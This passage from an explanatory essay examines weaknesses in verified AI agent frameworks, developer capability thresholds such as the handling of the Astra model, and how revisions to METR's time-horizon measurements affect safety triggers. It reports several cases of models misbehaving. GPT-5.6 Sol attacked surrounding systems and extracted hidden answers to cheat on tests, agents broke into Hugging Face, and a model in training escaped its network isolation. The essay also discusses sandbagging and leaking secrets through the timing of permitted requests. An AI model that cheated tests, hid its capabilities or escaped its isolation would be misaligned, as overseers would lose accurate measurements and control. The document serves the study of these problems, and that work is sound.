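Even so, part of one specification placed no limit on what the document agent did. The standard template had no field for the information that this agent used. When the AI could see the code, it noticed the mismatch and left the template's field blank. Dafny accepted the resulting rule because a statement such as "every file on this list is in the permitted folder" is true when the list is empty. When the code was hidden, the AI used a field from the template as a stand-in, and the rule had some effect.

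Moon and Varshney also recommend testing that each such list can gain entries. This would catch a list that stays empty, but not one that records only some of the agent's actions. A rule can also be too literal. If the framework checks only a file's path, a link inside the permitted folder could lead to a file outside it, as happened with the deleted live files in the previous section.

### Effects that bypass the boundary

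The theorem's guarantee holds on a real computer only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this condition "effect exclusivity" and assume it rather than prove it. If the agent can also reach the network through another part of the program, the proof doesn't cover those actions.

The theorem also covers only the detailed model of the framework, not the Python program that runs. The model leaves out timing, hardware faults, several processes running at once, and side channels, which are unintended ways for information to leak. An agent might reveal a secret through the pauses between permitted requests, and the model would show no violation. Users also have to trust Dafny, its translation into Python, and the code that turns the AI's text into a typed action. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in parts like these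 in other verified systems.

The team tested the finished program with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and the program recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the translation, but any effect that bypassed the recording would be missing from the record. An outside user would also need a way to confirm that the program on their computer is the one in the proof. Ammann lists this among the open problems for the ARIA programme.

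Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which is software that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Most sandboxes rely on parts of the operating system that nobody has formally verified. For example, Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of Linux that let programs gain powers they should not have had, went unnoticed for nearly a decade. People had assumed, without claiming a proof, that Linux kept programs within their permissions, and the flaw showed that this assumption was false.

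Moon and Varshney stress that their guarantee doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable agent can be more likely to get around it. Suppose the software has a gap that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding in each session. After a million sessions, there is a 63% chance that some agent has found it. If a more capable agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per session, the overall chance reaches 63% after a thousand sessions, even though the framework, the proof and the gap are unchanged.

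## Developers' capability thresholds and revised measurements

A more capable model is more likely to find a gap in the software around it and can do more damage afterwards. Several AI developers therefore test each new model and add safeguards when the results cross a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are both control policies in which the measurements are test results and the actions range from extra monitoring to a halt in development. Neither has a safety proof, which would require a limit on the error in capability measurements. The measurements of 2026 changed so much that such a limit is hard to set.

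### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It aims to prevent severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

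No single test directly measures whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests of related skills, with scores set in advance that indicate the model may have reached one. If the company needs more evidence, experts investigate further, for example by attacking realistic targets with the model's help. A Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

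These judgements make the policy hard to analyse. A proof about a control policy depends on which action follows from each measurement, but two careful groups could choose different actions from the same scores. Judgement has an advantage over a fixed rule, because people can notice when a reading makes no sense.

The framework does allow for one kind of measurement error, which is underestimating what a model can do. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound because people may later find better ways to use the model. To get closer to the model's full capability, testers use a version that rarely refuses, along with the best supporting software they have. If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, OpenAI would look for a test that overcomes the problem or use a cautious upper estimate.

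### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

When a test gives a range of plausible values instead of a single number, a developer could act when the whole range is above the danger level, when the best estimate is, or when any part of the range is. Under the last rule, the developer acts whenever it can't rule out danger, so the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the model is safe.

OpenAI took this approach on 7 August 2026 with Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of preliminary tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet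 meet the stricter requirements.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The team worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

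By OpenAI's own assessment, then, the August warning was not a false alarm. But we can't tell from one case how often the rule would stop work on a harmless model.

Anthropic had used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter protections against weapons misuse but could no longer clearly rule out that need. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A model can therefore be dangerous and still fall below a threshold, because the threshold covers one particular danger.

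The 2025 framework also committed OpenAI to something stronger, halting development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so no general halt followed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this satisfied the commitment, because the framework had left the Critical standard for OpenAI to write later.

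### What the precautions cost

OpenAI has disclosed some of the delays and resources involved. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Monitoring a model's work took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work itself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company moved 25% of its production engineers towards security around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

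The threshold rule was only partly responsible for this. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI gave both that incident and the warning about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Brockman linked the engineers' move only to the incident. Nobody has published a separate figure for the effect of the "cannot rule out" decision.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. It gave no false-alarm rate, but if misuse is rare, most flagged tasks will probably be harmless, as with the monitor in the first section.

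It is harder to say what the precautions prevented. OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. In other tests, people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These are large improvements, but we don't know how Astra would have behaved without the extra weeks of work, or whether anyone would have used it for a serious attack.

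OpenAI also tested its older safeguards against the July incident and believes that those on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it everywhere. OpenAI acknowledged that, before the incident, its monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools.

In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a model in training got past its network isolation. The halt lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This time OpenAI acted because of what the model had done, without waiting for a capability score to cross a threshold.

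### Rules that a developer can rewrite

A proof about a control policy stops applying if someone changes the policy. Developers write their own thresholds, so they can change the policy at any time. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the revised policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

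OpenAI's framework has a clause with a similar effect. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause reflects the fact that one company's restraint achieves less if its competitors show none, but it also makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

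Laws may limit some of these changes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. But OpenAI said that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, and those laws would presumably not prevent the company from weakening those practices.

Other revisions have made the rules stricter. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI described safety cases as a long-term goal because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported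 that, by November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

These reviews make the policy less dependent on any one measurement. If a review happens at every stage, a test score that is too low can't by itself let a dangerous model through. But the reviewers still need to know what the model can do, so measurement errors can mislead them.

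### One model, three readings

The time horizon is a widely used measure of capability from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a time horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR (2026) pointed out in January that the time horizon is not how long an AI system can work on its own, and that many readers overestimate its precision.

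Suppose a developer decides that a time horizon of 40 hours is dangerous. No real policy uses this number, but it illustrates how the measurements would affect a threshold rule. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways: counting cheating attempts as failures, discarding them, and counting them as successes.

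The table compares the results with the first published value for Claude Opus 4.6, which the news site Aigazine reported:

| Measurement | Estimate | 95% range | Is the estimate above 40 hours? | Can the range rule out 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first value | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 hours | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No, but only just |
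| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Yes | No |

A rule that follows the best estimate would allow GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard scoring and stop it under the other two. A "cannot rule out" rule would stop it under all three, but only because the ranges are so wide. That rule would also have stopped Claude Opus 4.6, whose best estimate was far below the threshold. A developer that waited for the whole range to exceed 40 hours would not have acted on any of the three ranges in the table.

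None of the scoring methods is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, in which case counting the attempt as a failure understates its ability, or it might have cheated because it was stuck. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. It used other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This judgement was sensible, and METR could not have reached it by applying a fixed threshold to the time horizon. But OpenAI had supplied the other scores, and METR noted that the company had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any of its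 conclusions.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced a test of how well AI copes with unfamiliar environments, first gave 0.37% as the best score of any leading model. A revised version a month later gave 0.50%, with a different model in the lead. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reported that in September Astra scored 62.7% on this test with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing long tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) described an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A developer with a threshold on any of these scores might have to reverse a decision even though the model had not changed.

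### How a modelling mistake changed the readings

METR's own correction in March came from the statistics. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50%.

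As METR (2026) explained, the software had also penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. With β at 1, the curve through this point gives a time horizon of 8 hours. With β at 0.8, the flatter curve through the same point doesn't fall to 50% until 11.3 hours. Strong models succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their time horizons depend heavily on the slope.

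Removing the penalty reduced recent time horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is now 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% below the first published figure. The old estimates were too high, so a threshold rule that used them would have triggered too early.

METR then examined what else could change the results:

| Source of uncertainty | Possible effect on recent 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
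| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually little change for others |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

The human times are uncertain partly because METR has few measurements for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, only five have measured times, and METR estimated the rest (METR, 2026). No task takes longer than 30 hours, so a reading of 40 hours or more requires extending the curve beyond the data.

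METR also found that a model's score can fall when its performance improves. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper. This is a problem for threshold rules, which rely on the score rising as the model improves.

### How early the trigger must act

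A developer can allow for measurement error by acting when a reading is still below the danger level. The margin between that reading and the danger level also has to cover growth in capability between tests. For example, if the time horizon doubles every four months, the developer tests every three months, and a reading may be up to 20% too low, the margin has to cover three months of growth as well as the measurement error.

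In the worst case, the reading is just below the trigger, so the developer does nothing. The true value is then almost the trigger divided by 0.8. Over the next three months it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or 1.68. For the true value to stay at or below the danger level until the next test,

trigger ≤ 0.8 / 1.68 × danger level ≈ **48% of the danger level**

If 40 hours is dangerous, the developer has to act at a reading of 19 hours. Other assumptions give other triggers:

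| Time between tests | Largest underestimate | Trigger, as a share of the danger level | Trigger for a 40-hour danger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 20% | 67% | 26.9 hours |
| 3 months | None | 59% | 23.8 hours |
| 3 months | 20% | 48% | 19.0 hours |
| 3 months | 50% | 30% | 11.9 hours |
| 6 months | 20% | 28% | 11.3 hours |

With tests every three months, growth between tests takes up more of the margin than a 20% measurement error does, so testing more often helps a lot. If the developer also needs a month to put safeguards in place, the trigger falls from 48% to 40%.

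Because of this margin, a 48% trigger restricts models 1.3 to 4.3 months before they become dangerous if the readings are accurate, depending on when the test happens. For a company that competes on speed, this delay could be more damaging than all of OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026.

The assumed growth rate may also be too low. In January, METR reported that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, a doubling every 3.5 months. At that rate, the trigger would have to be at 44%. The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but a new training run can produce a sudden jump. A developer could deal with this by testing models during training as well as afterwards, as OpenAI's framework allows.

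### Interest rates and revised data

Central banks have worked with this problem for decades. They set interest rates using economic data that statisticians later revise, and economists have studied how much the revisions matter. A common example is a rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustain without pushing up inflation. Suppose the first data show inflation of 3% and an output gap of −2%. The rule then gives an interest rate of 4.5%. If revisions later raise inflation to 3.4% and the gap to 1%, the rule gives 6.6% for the same quarter. A central bank that followed the rule exactly using the first data would have set the rate 2.1 percentage points too low.

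Athanasios Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, reconstructed the information that US Federal Reserve staff had in each quarter from 1987 to 1992. He then compared the rule's recommendations based on that information with those based on revised data, and found that they differed considerably. He also showed that researchers who use only revised data can misunderstand past decisions, because they judge policymakers by numbers that nobody had at the time.

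The output gap causes much of the trouble. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that revisions to the gap were about as large as the gap itself. Most of the change came from new estimates of the economy's long-term trend, not from corrections to the published data. Similarly, METR's March correction changed only the curve, not the test results.

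One response is attenuation, which means reacting less strongly to poorly measured quantities. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) studied rules that leave some of these quantities out. Many interest-rate rules compare unemployment with its natural rate, the level consistent with stable inflation, which nobody can observe. Suppose both unemployment and its natural rate are 6%, but the central bank believes the natural rate is 5%. It will think the economy is weak and keep interest rates too low for as long as it holds this belief.

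Orphanides and Williams recommended changing the interest rate in response to inflation and to *changes* in economic activity. Then the natural rate drops out:

(unemployment now − natural rate) − (unemployment before − natural rate) = unemployment now − unemployment before

In a model of the US economy, a central bank that underestimated measurement problems did significantly more harm than one that overestimated them. The model is specific to monetary policy, so this result doesn't necessarily apply to AI.

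A developer could copy the idea by starting a safety review whenever a model's reading has risen by 50% since the last review. If every reading is 20% too low, a true increase from 10 to 16 hours appears as an increase from 8 to 12.8 hours, which is still 60%. This works only if the percentage error is the same for both models. The penalty in METR's software had raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the growth between them. The danger also depends on whether a model has reached 40 hours, which a rule of this kind can't detect.

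### A measure with less noise

Developers could also choose a quantity that is easier to measure. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards for all developers, including limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI would set these limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. A test can average this over millions of words, so the result contains little random noise.

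But perplexity may be the wrong thing to measure, even if it can be measured precisely. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that different companies' values are hard to compare. A model could therefore become much better at cyberattacks while its perplexity stayed the same. Outsiders also can't check the values OpenAI published, because they come from the company's internal code.

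For the first limit, OpenAI suggested requiring developers to show that they can still monitor their models. This is closer to what the safeguards need, but it requires another measurement with its own errors. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits. In the same post, it complained that it had lost ground to competitors because of its own pause, without knowing whether they had comparable standards. InfoCom adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training new models by six weeks, which Anthropic said was unrelated to any safety incident.

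### Testing a rule against past revisions

Orphanides's method suggests how a developer could argue that its threshold rule tolerates revisions. The developer would first need to save every version of its measurements, as economists do with economic data. METR already does some of this. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the results from the original set of tasks alongside those from the current one and links to the code and raw data.

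The developer could then replay past decisions with the data available at the time and count how many a later revision would have reversed. With a trigger at 19 hours, the March correction would not have changed the decision on Claude Opus 4.6, because the original estimate of 14.5 hours and the corrected estimate of 12 hours are both below it. With a trigger at 13 hours, the developer would have restricted the model and then found that the corrected estimate was below the trigger. The developer can compare several triggers this way before committing to one.

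The conformal rule described earlier can also help set the margin from past revisions, but it needs at least 19 of them for a 5% miss rate. METR's March correction changed many models' values at once, but all for the same reason, so it counts as closer to one revision than to 20.

The larger problem is that the next revision may be of a new kind. A developer who set the margin in March might reasonably have allowed for readings 20% too low, which gives the 19-hour trigger. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours under METR's standard method, so this developer would not have acted. If discarding the cheating attempts gives the better estimate, the true value was 71 hours, more than six times the reading and well above the danger level.

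The trigger would have to be at about 3.8 hours to cover an error of that size, and at about 1 hour to cover the value of 270 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed both by a wide margin, even on the corrected data, so either trigger would restrict models that nobody considered close to the danger level.

A developer could instead treat disagreement between scoring methods as a reason to act. The 19-hour trigger assumes that the true value is at most 1.25 times the reading, but METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of at least 24. The developer could add safeguards until other evidence explains the difference, much as METR looked at other benchmarks before reaching its conclusion. This works only for problems that testers have noticed. METR could calculate three values because it looked for cheating and found it. If a model deliberately failed the hardest tasks and nobody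 noticed, every scoring method would give a low reading, and the developer would see no disagreement.
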